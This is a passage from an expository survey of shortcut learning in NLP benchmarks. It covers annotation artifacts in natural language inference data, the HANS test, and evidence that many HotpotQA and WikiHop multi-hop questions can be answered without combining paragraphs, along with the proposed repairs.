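Some of the clearest evidence about shortcuts comes from another crowdsourced test, natural language inference. The model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For SNLI, the first large English dataset of this kind, researchers showed crowdworkers photo captions as premises and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label.

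In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for 67.0% of SNLI's test items, even though the question makes no sense without the premise. Always choosing the most common label would have been right for 34.3%. On MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of text, the classifier was right for 53.9% of items on one test set and 52.3% on another, against about 35% for the most common label. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports that Poliak and colleagues found hypothesis-only models did better than always choosing the most common label on six of ten datasets.

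The classifier succeeded because hurried workers fell into habits. To contradict a caption, they often wrote that nobody was there or that the person was sleeping. To write something that had to be true, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or said the scene was outdoors. For neutral hypotheses, they often added a reason or purpose that the caption didn't mention. Gururangan and colleagues called these patterns annotation artifacts, a term that now covers any shortcut a dataset's authors create through the way they write.

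Gururangan and colleagues also divided the test items into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three stronger models, which were given both sentences, got 93.4% of the easy SNLI items right and 72.7% of the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. But the best model must also be using something that the classifier could not, because it got most of the hard items right.

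A model may find the right answer through word associations in its training data. Feng and colleagues took a version of BERT that saw only the hypothesis and gave it one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, solving 15% of the items it had previously missed. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera", and the model correctly chose contradiction. A person given only that word from the premise would have no reason to choose that label, but several similar items in the training data had premises about children smiling at a camera.

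*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tests a shortcut that uses both sentences, in which a model assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of the premise's words. The rule gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". It fails for the same hypothesis if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". In MultiNLI's training data, 2,158 examples fit the rule and only 261 contradict it, so training does little to discourage a model from learning it.

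The HANS test has 30,000 sentence pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but in half of them the premise does not entail the hypothesis. BERT and three other models, all trained on MultiNLI, labelled nearly every pair as entailment. On the pairs without entailment, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, while guessing would have given 50%. BERT was wrong every time on pairs such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

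Crowdworkers also found HANS difficult, averaging 76% accuracy. But they did equally well whether or not the premise entailed the hypothesis, so their mistakes didn't come from the same rule. Three linguists averaged 97%.

HANS is stronger evidence than a hypothesis-only baseline because it uses cases in which the shortcut and the correct reading give different answers. BERT's performance on HANS also depended heavily on its training data. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar examples to MultiNLI's training set, increasing its size by about 8%, BERT did very well on HANS. The improvement carried over to some sentence types left out of the added examples but not to others, and BERT's accuracy on one omitted type was 0%.

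### Available shortcuts and used shortcuts

A model that could solve an item with a shortcut may still solve it by reading. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare training a model to teaching a person from examples that contain giveaways. A student who sees only half of each example has to learn the giveaways, but one who sees the whole example may learn to do the task properly.

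They tested this with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They chose items that a simple model had got right without the premise, or without much sensitivity to word order, since these were the most likely to contain artifacts. Then they rewrote only the premise, so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis had a little girl riding her ox in a desert. The original premise put her in a lush green field, which made the hypothesis a contradiction. The new premise had an ox carrying her through the Sahara. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would have kept its old answer.

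RoBERTa got more than 70% of the edited items right for almost every kind of change, so it was clearly using the premise. The exception was SNLI items whose label changed from neutral to entailment, where it got only 42%. Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that a strong partial-input baseline warns that a model might be ignoring part of the item but doesn't prove it.

Their result doesn't contradict HANS, because the two studies test different shortcuts. A model can use the premise, as RoBERTa did, but only to check whether its words overlap with the hypothesis. Similarly, showing that a model needs the passage to answer SQuAD questions wouldn't rule out word matching.

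The same limit applies to the test in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023), which covers ten datasets. For reading comprehension, the test replaces the passage with an unrelated one and checks whether the model changes its answer to "no answer". How much models relied on one part of the item depended mostly on the dataset, and in some datasets with strong artifacts the models did not rely on them. A model that only matches words could also pass, because an unrelated passage will seldom contain the question's key words.

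Ray Choudhury and colleagues set out the steps a competent reader would take to answer two kinds of question, then checked whether five BERT-family models depended on the same words. For a question that compares two things, such as which of two films came out earlier, the relevant word is "earlier". For a question about whom a pronoun refers to, the relevant words are the pronoun and the names or phrases that stand for the same person.

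Researchers used two methods, one of which was to edit the item so that the correct answer changed. When they replaced "earlier" with "later", RoBERTa's F1 fell only from 99.4 to 98.9. It fell to 77.2 when they used comparison words that were missing from the training data, which suggests that RoBERTa had partly learned particular words instead of the general idea of comparing. On the pronoun questions, they added a sentence that changed whom the question was about. RoBERTa fell from 92.0 to 70.7, and a large version of BERT fell from 86.2 to 50.8.

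The other method estimated how much each word contributed to the model's answer. In one version, called occlusion, the researchers hid a word and measured how far the model's confidence fell. Another, integrated gradients, calculated each word's influence from the model's internal arithmetic. The two gave conflicting results. On comparison questions, the smallest model's reliance on the expected words matched the editing results in 86% of cases according to integrated gradients, but in only 16% according to occlusion. Until researchers know which version to trust, these estimates are weaker evidence of how a model reads than changing the text and checking how the answer changes.

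Ray Choudhury and colleagues also tried their fixed matching rule on the pronoun questions, where it had an F1 of 21.5, compared with about 51 for the smallest BERT model. The models' failures on the edited items show that they were not following the pronouns reliably, but they were using something that worked considerably better than this one shortcut.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns fine-tuned models and may not carry over to prompted LLMs. But Elazar and colleagues found signs that an LLM can pick up shortcuts from the examples in its prompt. As they gave GPT-3 more examples, it became more accurate but less likely to change its answer when they replaced part of the item. They tested prompting only on pairs of sentences, and GPT-3 is much weaker than the LLMs of 2026, so we can learn little from this result about how current models handle a passage.

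*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies the distinction between available and used shortcuts to a newer task, in which a judge must find the error in a record of an AI agent's work. The test moves one cue in the record but leaves the error in place, so if the judge's answer changes, the cue must be responsible. Because the method requires only the judge's answers, researchers could use it on an LLM whose inner workings are secret. In a reading test, they could move the words that the question shares with the passage away from the answer without changing the meaning.

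## Do questions written to need two paragraphs really need both?

SQuAD's questions rarely require a reader to combine facts from different sentences, so matching a question to one sentence is often enough. Multi-hop questions are a remedy, because they are written so that the answer depends on facts in two or more places. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, define a hop as one step in a chain of reasoning, where each conclusion is a necessary premise for the next. Suppose someone asks who was president of the United States in the year the Second World War began. If one text gives the year and another lists presidents by year, the reader needs two hops. But if a third text has both facts in one sentence, the reader needs only one. Mavi and colleagues therefore advise dataset makers to ensure that no single text is enough to answer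 the question.

### Building HotpotQA

HotpotQA has 112,779 questions. In *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) report that arbitrary sets of paragraphs worked badly in trials because most sets gave crowdworkers nothing sensible to ask about all of them. The team used Wikipedia's links instead. If the first paragraph of one article links to another article, the two subjects are usually related, and a question can start from one and end at the other. For example, to answer "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", a reader goes from the paragraph about Radiohead to the one about Thom Yorke, which contains his date of birth. Yorke is the bridge entity, and the question is a bridge question.

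Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the first paragraphs of two linked articles, wrote a question that needed both, and marked the sentences that supported the answer. Most answers are spans of text, as in SQuAD. Some workers earned bonuses for writing the most questions and others for writing the most per hour, which gave them a reason to work quickly.

For about a quarter of the questions, workers saw paragraphs about two items from the same list, such as a list of basketball players, and wrote a question comparing them, like "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" Yang and colleagues noticed that one paragraph can be enough to answer such a question. Anyone who reads that Iron Maiden are British can answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" without looking up AC/DC. They therefore had workers write some yes-or-no questions, such as "Are Iron Maiden and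 AC/DC from the same country?", which requires both paragraphs.

The researchers also tried to screen out questions that needed only one paragraph. They read three to ten questions from each of the most productive workers, who had written more than 70% of the data. If nearly all of a worker's sample needed only one paragraph, they moved all of that worker's questions into an easy training set, which ended up with 18,089 questions. They then trained a strong model of the time on the rest and moved the 56,814 questions it answered correctly with high confidence into the training data too. The test questions came from what remained. This made the test hard for the models of early 2018, but those models could also fail on questions that needed only one paragraph.

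HotpotQA has two settings. In the distractor setting, a model receives ten paragraphs in random order. Two are the gold paragraphs the worker wrote the question about, and eight are distractors that a search program picks from Wikipedia because they share words and word pairs with the question. In the open setting, the model must search the first paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million in total.

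The human F1 score on HotpotQA is 91.4, compared with 59.0 for Yang and colleagues' own model in the distractor setting. They calculated the human score on 1,000 questions by scoring the answer of the worker who wrote each question against answers from at least three other people. The score therefore shows how often other people agreed with the question's author, who had chosen the answer.

Yang and colleagues read 100 development and test questions and judged that 6 needed only one of the two paragraphs and 2 had no answer.

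### Building WikiHop

Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel (2017), in *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*, generated WikiHop's questions automatically from Wikidata, a database in which each fact has a subject, a relation and an object. For example, one fact is that the Hanging Gardens of Mumbai are in the country India, and removing "India" leaves a query with a blank to fill in.

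A program first discards any query whose answer appears in the Wikipedia article about its subject. It then follows links from that article to others, in chains of up to three documents. The article on the gardens leads to the article on Mumbai, which mentions India, and to the article on the Arabian Sea, which mentions India, Pakistan, Iran and Somalia. The documents in these chains become the passage, and the countries become the answer options. WikiHop has 51,318 queries, and the average training query has about 14 documents and 20 options.

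This process created its own shortcut. For example, if the article on London was among the documents, the answer was usually the United Kingdom, whatever the query. A rule that used only such pairings of document and answer answered 74.6% of the queries correctly. Welbl and colleagues removed the queries with the most frequent pairings, which cut the training set from about 528,000 queries to 43,738 and the rule's accuracy to 36.7%.

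The share of WikiHop queries that need several documents depends on who judges them. In a sample of 100 that Welbl and colleagues judged themselves, 9 needed only one. Crowdworkers saw just the chain of documents leading to the right answer. Among the queries whose answer they thought followed from the text, they judged a single document enough for 44.1%. One query asks for the citizenship of Witold Cichy. His article calls him a Polish footballer, and a second article places his home town in Poland. The program treated the second document as necessary because the first never uses the word "Poland", but no human reader would need it. The researchers responded by making a checked version of the test set, with only the queries that at least two of three workers thought required several documents.

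### One animal in ten paragraphs

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, give a HotpotQA question that asks for the former name of the animal protected by the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala. According to one gold paragraph, the reserve, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, protects bonobos. According to the other, the bonobo was once called the pygmy chimpanzee. Combining these facts gives the answer in two hops.

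The eight distractors describe an old quarry in northern France with rare plants, a French village with fossil beds, a wildlife refuge in Louisiana, a national park in Guadeloupe, and four small islands or reserves in the Caribbean. One island has goats, but only the bonobo paragraph is about an animal. A reader looking for an animal's former name can go straight to that paragraph, find the words "formerly called", and copy what follows without learning which animal the reserve protects.

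The distractors failed because of how the program chose them. The question's most distinctive words are the French name of a reserve, so the search returned other French nature reserves. These could mislead someone looking for the right reserve, but none includes a second animal that has changed its name. Min and colleagues conclude that whether a question needs several hops depends on both the question and the accompanying text. A worker who writes a two-part question cannot know whether it will need two steps, because the worker does not see the distractors.

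### A model that sees one paragraph at a time

To find out how common such cases are, Min and colleagues built a version of BERT that cannot combine paragraphs. The model reads the question with one paragraph, gives its best answer span, and produces four scores. Three of them show how strongly it favours the span, "yes" or "no" as the answer. The fourth, y_empty, shows how strongly it favours the view that the paragraph contains no answer. After doing this separately for all ten paragraphs, the program picks paragraph

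j = argmin_i y_empty(i)

which is the one least likely to be empty, and returns whichever of the span, "yes" or "no" scored highest there. In training, the target for y_empty was 0 for the paragraph with the answer and 1 for the others. The ten readings have no contact with each other until the program compares the final scores.

This model had an F1 of 67.08 on the development questions. The leading systems in March 2019, many of them designed to link paragraphs, scored between 66.71 and 69.76 on the hidden test set. The two sets contain different questions, but the comparison is reasonable because the HotpotQA team's own model scored nearly the same on both (58.28 and 58.99). One multi-hop system that was also built on BERT scored 68.49, so its multi-hop components added about 1.4 points.

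Min and colleagues also cut each question to five words, starting from the question word. The bonobo question becomes "What is the former name", which leaves out both the reserve and the animal. The model's F1 fell only to 52.13. Much of its score therefore comes from finding a phrase of the right type in a paragraph of the right type, the type matching that Sugawara and colleagues had studied on SQuAD.

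The model's F1 of 67.08 shows that a system could have come close to the top of the HotpotQA leaderboard in early 2019 without ever connecting two paragraphs. It does not mean that 67% of the questions can be answered in one step, because F1 includes partial credit and a guess is right half the time on questions with two possible answers. It also does not show how the other systems reached their scores.

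### People with a paragraph missing

Min and colleagues also tested people, all graduate students in language processing, on 200 bridge questions. One group saw all ten paragraphs and averaged an F1 of 87.37. Another group saw nine, without the gold paragraph that did not contain the answer, and averaged 82.06.

The researchers describe this as people solving more than 80% of the questions with a paragraph missing. F1 gives partial credit, so the share of fully correct answers could be lower. The two groups were made up of different people, so part of the 5.3-point gap may reflect one group being better at the task. Some students may also have already known the answers.

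Even so, the result changes how one should interpret the single-paragraph model. The graduate students who scored 82.06 can no doubt combine two facts, but they answered in one step because the test allowed it. A model that does the same may or may not be able to combine facts, and HotpotQA's distractor setting provides little evidence either way.

### Sorting the questions

To explain these scores, Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions from the development set by hand, taking the distractors into account.

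| Category | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both paragraphs | In what city is the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology? | 27 |
| Weak distractors | Which government post did the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* hold? | 35 |
| Redundant evidence | Which industrialist, the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? | 26 |
| Single step | When did Poison's album *Shut Up, Make Love* come out? | 8 |
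| Wrong or ambiguous reference answer | | 4 |

The Hefferline question needs both paragraphs because several of the ten paragraphs are about universities, so the reader has to find out where he taught. The Corliss Archer question has the same structure, but it takes only one step because only one of the ten paragraphs is about an actress with a government post. It might need both steps if the reader had to search all of Wikipedia, which has many such actresses. The Kaiser question would take one step even then, because Kaiser Ventures had one founder and the detail about shipbuilding isn't needed.

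This sample is small, and the sorting depended on the researchers' judgment. With 100 questions, the 27% figure has a margin of error of about nine points either way. It also seems inconsistent with the study of people. If 27% of bridge questions were impossible to answer without the missing paragraph, the students' score should have fallen by more than 20 points, but it fell by about 5. The most likely explanation is that the students guessed well. Min and colleagues note in a footnote that a model might also do well by choosing at random between two or three options of the right type.

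Yang and colleagues, who built HotpotQA, had found that only 6 of their 100 sampled questions needed just one of the gold paragraphs. Their result differs from Min and colleagues' partly because their check left out the distractors. But 34% of the bridge questions that Min and colleagues examined had redundant evidence or needed only a single step, and neither of these depends on distractors. Even if all six of Yang and colleagues' one-paragraph questions were bridge questions, they would make up only about 8% of the bridge questions in that sample.

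Yang and colleagues seem to have counted the facts a question mentions, while their critics counted the facts a reader needs to answer it. Yang and colleagues class 15% of their sample as questions in which the reader checks several properties of the answer, such as "Which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates was nicknamed 'The Cobra'?" One paragraph lists Dave Parker among the Pirates' players, and the other gives his nickname. A careful reader would check both, but the nickname alone is enough to find the answer.

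Comparison questions more often needed both paragraphs. Min and colleagues sorted these questions into groups using automatic rules based on words such as "older" and "both", and scored their single-paragraph model on each group.

| Category | Example | Share | Model's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both paragraphs | "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?" | 45% | 54.46 |
| Depends on the facts | Are both *Hot Rod* and *Memory of Our People* magazines? | 36% | 56.16 |
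| Single step | "Which writer was from England, Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers?" | 17% | 70.54 |

Whether a question in the middle group needs both paragraphs depends on the facts. A reader who learned that *Hot Rod* was not a magazine could answer "no" at once, but if it is one, the reader has to check the other item too. Most comparison questions have two possible answers, so scores in the mid-50s are close to what guessing would give. The single-step group has the flaw that the makers spotted in their Iron Maiden example. Their yes-or-no questions reduced that flaw but did not remove it.

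HotpotQA's collection procedure aimed for three bridge questions to every comparison question. If the test has the same mix, these figures imply that about 20% of all questions are bridge questions that need both paragraphs, and another 11% to 20% are comparison questions that do. Roughly 30% to 40% of HotpotQA questions would then need both paragraphs in the distractor setting, though the margin of error is wide because the sample is small.

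### One sentence at a time

A parallel study went further and tested models on single sentences. Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, reasoned that if a question really needs two facts from different places, a model that scores each sentence separately should not be able to pick the one with the answer. Their simpler model turns the question into a list of numbers q and each sentence i into a list s_i. The probability that the answer is in sentence i is

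P(i) = exp(s_i · Wq) / Σ_j exp(s_j · Wq)

where W is a table of numbers that the model learns in training. Their stronger model uses part of BiDAF, the SQuAD system, to compare the words of the question with those of the sentence before scoring it. Neither can use one sentence to help interpret another. The table gives the share of questions for which each method picked a sentence containing the answer.

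| Method | HotpotQA | WikiHop | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.4% | 6.5% | 22.1% |
| Simple model | 45.4% | 60.9% | 70.0% |
| Stronger model | 57.2% | 66.1% | 88.0% |

The models did better on SQuAD, as expected, since its questions were never meant to need several sentences. SQuAD also has fewer sentences to choose from, as the random scores show. But on both multi-hop datasets, the stronger model found the sentence containing the answer more than half the time.

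One HotpotQA question describes the Oberoi family as part of "a hotel company that has a head office in what city". The reader is supposed to learn from one paragraph that the family runs the Oberoi Group, and from another where the group has its headquarters. But the second paragraph describes the group as "a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", which is so close to the question's wording that a model can find the sentence without knowing who the Oberois are.

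The results for separate sentences overstate how many questions a model could answer this way. Finding the sentence that contains the answer is easier than answering, because a sentence can contain several plausible answers. Chen and Durrett acknowledge this and expect such cases to be a minority in HotpotQA. They also counted a choice as correct whenever the sentence contained the answer, which affects WikiHop more. In the Hanging Gardens query, a model that picked the sentence listing the countries around the Arabian Sea would have been marked right because India is on the list, though that sentence doesn't show which country the gardens are in.

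Chen and Durrett also suggest that BiDAF++, a full system that can read across paragraphs, may be doing no more than strong single-sentence reasoning, because it scores lower than their stronger sentence model. This argument is weak because the two scores measure different things. BiDAF++ had to produce the exact answer span, which it did for 42.45% of HotpotQA questions, while the sentence model only had to find the right sentence.

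### Answering without the documents

On WikiHop, Chen and Durrett also tested a baseline that received the query and the answer options but none of the documents. It chose the right option 59.7% of the time. Three published systems that did read the documents scored 56.0%, 62.8% and 64.8%. In a test by Welbl and colleagues, a person who read the documents for 100 queries got 74% right.

One reason is that the options often give the answer away. In an example from Chen and Durrett, a query asks for a man's employer, and only one option, the National Autonomous University of Mexico, is an organisation that could employ anyone. The model can also learn which answers tend to go with which kind of query. Welbl and colleagues anticipated this and capped each answer at 0.1% of the dataset. A simple rule that always chose the most common answer for that type of query still scored 38.8%, and the trained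 model learned to exploit a good deal more than this pattern.

WikiHop has a second version that blocks this shortcut by replacing every answer option, wherever it occurs, with an arbitrary code such as "MASK7". On that version, the rule based on common answers falls to 12.0%, about the same as guessing. The 59.7% result applies only to the ordinary version.

The masked version also provides some evidence that models can use several documents. When Welbl and colleagues deleted every document that mentioned none of the answer options, which removes many of the links in the chain, BiDAF's accuracy fell from 54.5% to 44.6%. But it fell only from 59.8% to 57.7% on the checked queries, which crowdworkers had judged to need several documents, and the loss should have been largest on those queries if BiDAF had been following the chains.

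WikiHop's multiple-choice format partly explains why models score high on it without the documents. To test this, Chen and Durrett turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by adding nine random names from the documents to each correct answer. A model without the documents then got 68.0% right, when guessing would have given 10%. Two models that had the documents got only 68.8% and 70.0%. But a model trained to mark spans in the text, and restricted to the ten options only at test time, got 76.0%. They concluded that training on spans discourages a model from relying on the options. Because they chose the wrong options at random, many were probably easy to rule out, and the 68.0% is weak evidence about the published HotpotQA, which gives models no options.

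### Can a model skip a step, and does it?

The 2019 studies show that a model *can* do well without connecting facts, but not how often the successful multi-hop systems did so. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, tried to measure this for any given model. In one of their examples, the question is, in effect, which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. A reader should find the year, 1947, and then the country that became independent that year. But only one sentence in the text gives a country and the time of its independence, so a model can answer "India" without knowing when the Cold War began.

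The researchers make two copies of each item, each missing a different one of the two necessary facts. The model answers each copy separately, and they keep the answer it was more confident about. If that answer is correct, the model reached it without seeing both facts at once. For each question, they take the lower of the model's score on the original item and its score for the kept answer. The average of these lower scores is the part of the model's total score that it could have earned without connecting the facts.

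XLNet, a large fine-tuned model, had an F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, but Trivedi and colleagues attributed only 17.5 of those points to combining facts. A much simpler model earned about as many points that way. They concluded that most of the apparent progress on HotpotQA had come from models getting better at answering without combining facts.

This comes closer to measuring what models do than anything in the 2019 studies, but it shares a problem with partial-input baselines. A model that combines both facts when it has them might still guess well when one is missing. The 17.5 points are therefore better understood as a minimum for how much XLNet gained from having both facts together.

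### Large language models may need neither paragraph

These experiments used fine-tuned models. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) ran similar tests on Llama-2-13B, a 2023 LLM given only a few example questions in its prompt. Its F1 was 68.7 on ordinary HotpotQA questions and 44.2 on questions from the set by Trivedi and colleagues, with the linking paragraph missing. Bhuiya and colleagues took this as confirmation that LLMs also exploit HotpotQA's shortcuts.

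They also used 1,000 questions that other researchers had each split into two simpler ones. On 10.7% of the questions, the model answered the full question correctly but got at least one of the simpler ones wrong, which suggests a shortcut. These cases made up about a fifth of its correct answers, compared with nearly half for fine-tuned models in earlier work. On another 25%, it answered both simpler questions correctly but got the full question wrong. So some HotpotQA questions did require this model to combine two facts, and it often failed to do so.

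An LLM may also succeed with a paragraph missing because it already knew the missing fact. HotpotQA's questions are about popular subjects on Wikipedia, which are likely to appear in the model's training data. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to judge whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer questions from HotpotQA and two other sets. When the text was judged insufficient, the best models of 2024 still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time. Memory doesn't explain all of this success, because models still got many such questions right after the researchers removed the ones the models could answer without any text.

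The simplest check for newer models is to remove all ten paragraphs. *GRASP* (Jenkins, Vinayak and Hu, 2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash 1,000 HotpotQA questions with no text, and the model had an F1 of 53.2. When a search program supplied passages, the model's score rose to 70.2. On MuSiQue, a later multi-hop dataset with fewer shortcuts, it scored 29.1 with no text. *GRASP* describes HotpotQA as nearly solved and its answers as deeply ingrained in the models' memory. The experiment can't distinguish a model that knows the facts from one that has seen the questions.

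A model's memory may also supply just one of the two steps. *Hi-Q* (2026) tests a system that splits a question into smaller searches, and reports that GPT-5 often filled in bridge entities that no search had returned. A model that already knows the Lomako reserve protects bonobos needs only the paragraph with the animal's old name, even if the distractors include ten other animals. Without any text, GPT-5 had an F1 of 37.6 on MuSiQue, against 21.7 for the older and smaller GPT-4o mini. A model that knows more needs fewer of the paragraphs, so its score shows less about whether it can combine them.

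## Can multi-paragraph questions be repaired so that every step is needed?

The bonobo question takes one step because only one animal in its ten paragraphs was once called something else. Distractors about other renamed animals would make the second step necessary again. Min and colleagues tried to find better distractors automatically. For each HotpotQA question, they took the 50 Wikipedia introductions that shared the most words and word pairs with it. They ran their single-paragraph model, which cannot combine facts from different paragraphs, on all 50 and kept the eight it rated most likely to contain the answer. Fewer than one in ten of these were among the original distractors.

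The model's F1 dropped from 67.08 to 46.84, but it rose to 60.10 when Min and colleagues chose distractors for the training questions in the same way and retrained the model. They also tried keeping only candidate distractors of the same type as the gold paragraphs, so that a question about a person came with paragraphs about other people. On this version, the original model scored 40.73 and the retrained one 58.42.

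The retrained model still read one paragraph at a time, so it had not learned to connect facts. It recovered about two-thirds of the performance it had lost by getting used to the new distractors. Min and colleagues don't say which cues it used, but the gold paragraphs may have stood out. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi and colleagues (2021) later gave a model the ten paragraphs of each HotpotQA item without the question, and it picked out the gold ones with an F1 of 67.6. Unlike Min and colleagues' model, that model saw all ten at once, so it could also use links between paragraphs.

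### Searching all of Wikipedia

HotpotQA's open setting looks like a natural repair because models must search all of Wikipedia, which includes many animals with former names. The single-paragraph model scored only 38.40 F1 in this setting when a search program supplied ten paragraphs.

Min and colleagues attribute most of this low score to the search. The Lomako question never mentions bonobos, so a program that looks for the question's words doesn't find the paragraph with the answer. Supplying 500 paragraphs raised F1 only to 39.12, but adding the gold paragraphs to those 500 raised it to 53.12.

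A system that never receives the right paragraph will usually fail, however well it reasons. A low score in the open setting is therefore poor evidence that the questions need reasoning, and a higher score may only mean that a system searches better. The open setting does require two steps in one sense, because a system must learn from the first paragraph which animal to search for next. But a one-step reader still scored 53.12 with 500 distractors, so it could find many of the answers.

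Search is still a bottleneck. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) examined the 6,404 separate steps in the development questions of MuSiQue, a later dataset, and found that the retrieved passages lacked the needed fact for 50.9% of those steps.

### Fake paragraphs that break word matching

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, wrote distractors to stop models from finding an answer by matching words in the question to a single paragraph. To answer one HotpotQA question, the reader must find what the IFFHS, a football statistics body, voted the father of the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel in 1992. One paragraph identifies the father as Peter Schmeichel, and another reports that the IFFHS voted him World's Best Goalkeeper. None of HotpotQA's original distractors mentions a similar vote, so a model can find the answer by matching "voted",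 "IFFHS" and "1992", without identifying the father. Jiang and Bansal found a shortcut like this in 26 of 50 bridge questions.

Jiang and Bansal's program copies the paragraph that contains the answer, swaps the answer for a similar one and changes the name of the subject. For example, one question depends on the fact that the singer Sachin Warrier once worked for Tata Consultancy Services, which has its headquarters in Mumbai. The fake paragraph describes an Indian technology company called Valencia Street Circuit Limited, with headquarters in Delhi. A model that only looks for a company's headquarters now finds two cities, and it needs the fact about Warrier's employer to choose between them. Mumbai is still the right answer, because Warrier never worked for the invented company. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 of these items and found none in which a fake paragraph contradicted the original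 answer.

One study replaced some of the original distractors with up to four fake paragraphs for each gold paragraph that contained the answer. A strong model's exact-match score fell from 42.32 to 26.67. In 96.3% of the questions it had previously answered correctly but now got wrong, its answer included text from a fake paragraph.

Training on items with fakes raised the score to 37.65. When the researchers also trained the model to mark the sentences that support its answer, it scored 44.65 with the fakes and 45.12 without them. This model read all the paragraphs together, so it may have learned to connect them, but it may also have learned to spot the fakes. The fake company's name appeared nowhere else in the text, so a model could ignore any paragraph whose title no other paragraph mentioned. To prevent this, Jiang and Bansal added another document that mentioned the same title, but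 they could not rule out every such trick.

This kind of repair does not work for every question. For example, the paragraph about *The Babadook* is enough to answer who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut, because it names Kent as director, calls the film her debut and lists the producers. A fake paragraph could make a second step necessary only by contradicting the real one. About a third of the bridge questions that Min and colleagues sorted by hand need only one paragraph, whichever distractors accompany it.

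### Asking for the intermediate answers

Another approach is to leave the paragraphs alone and check whether a model can answer each part of the question. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) used software to split 1,000 HotpotQA bridge questions into two parts each, then checked the results by hand. One question asks in which year Guns N' Roses did a promo for a film with Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. A model correctly answered 1999. When asked only for the film, the model chose *True Lies*, another Schwarzenegger film, instead of *End of Days*. It could have found the year from the band's name alone.

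Three leading systems got at least one part wrong in 49.8% to 60.4% of the questions they had answered correctly. These figures are somewhat inflated, because exact match counts harmless differences as errors, such as a missing "from" before a pair of dates. Tang and colleagues also tried a looser rule, which lowered the range to 38% to 49%.

Even then, a model that gets a part wrong hasn't necessarily skipped that step, because it trained on long questions and might do badly on short ones. But if a model uses the first answer to find the second, it should answer the whole question correctly much more often when it gets the first part right. The table below, calculated from Tang and colleagues' counts under the looser rule, gives the range across the three systems.

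| | Among whole questions answered correctly | Among whole questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| First part correct | 68% to 73% | 56% to 66% |
| Second part correct | 74% to 86% | 25% to 31% |

The second row is unsurprising, because the second part has the same answer as the whole question. But the first row shows that whether a system could name the film made little difference to whether it got the year right, which suggests that these systems often went straight to the last step.

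Teaching a model the steps helps only a little. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, trained a model to give the supporting sentences and the chain of facts along with its answer. On a small version of HotpotQA, its F1 rose from 66.4 to 69.4. It also relied less on where the answer was in a paragraph. But it did no better on the separate parts of a question, or on inverted questions, where "Who was born first?" became "Who was born later?" Getting the chain of facts right helped the model find the right answer in only 37.5% of cases, which suggests that a model can learn to write out the steps without using them to reach its answer.

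### Making the model notice a missing fact

The disconnected-facts test from 2020 removes each necessary fact in turn to measure how well a model could do without connecting them. In the same paper, Trivedi and colleagues used this idea to repair the questions. They gave each question three versions, one with both necessary facts and two that each lack one of them. The model has to say which versions contain enough information, and it gets no credit if it misjudges any of the three.

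In the Cold War example, a model that only looks for a country's independence will answer "India" even when the Cold War's date is missing. It will wrongly mark that version as sufficient and get no credit.

Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet to score as highly as possible without connecting facts. Its F1 was 59.8 on the original HotpotQA questions and 40.7 on the new ones. It could still score points on the new questions because a model can check separately whether the text gives the date the Cold War started and whether it gives the date a country became independent, without noticing whether the years match.

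They also compared their repair with Jiang and Bansal's fake paragraphs, using a stricter score that required the right supporting sentences as well as the right answer. A model that didn't connect facts could still score 47 with the fake paragraphs, 36 with the sufficiency test and 33 with both.

The disconnected-facts test has a flaw that matters more for newer models. If a model already knows when the Cold War began, it can connect the two facts without the missing sentence, and the test would count this as a failure to connect them. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and expect it to affect the sufficiency version less, since a model that connects facts should be better at judging whether the text is complete.

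### Building questions from single steps

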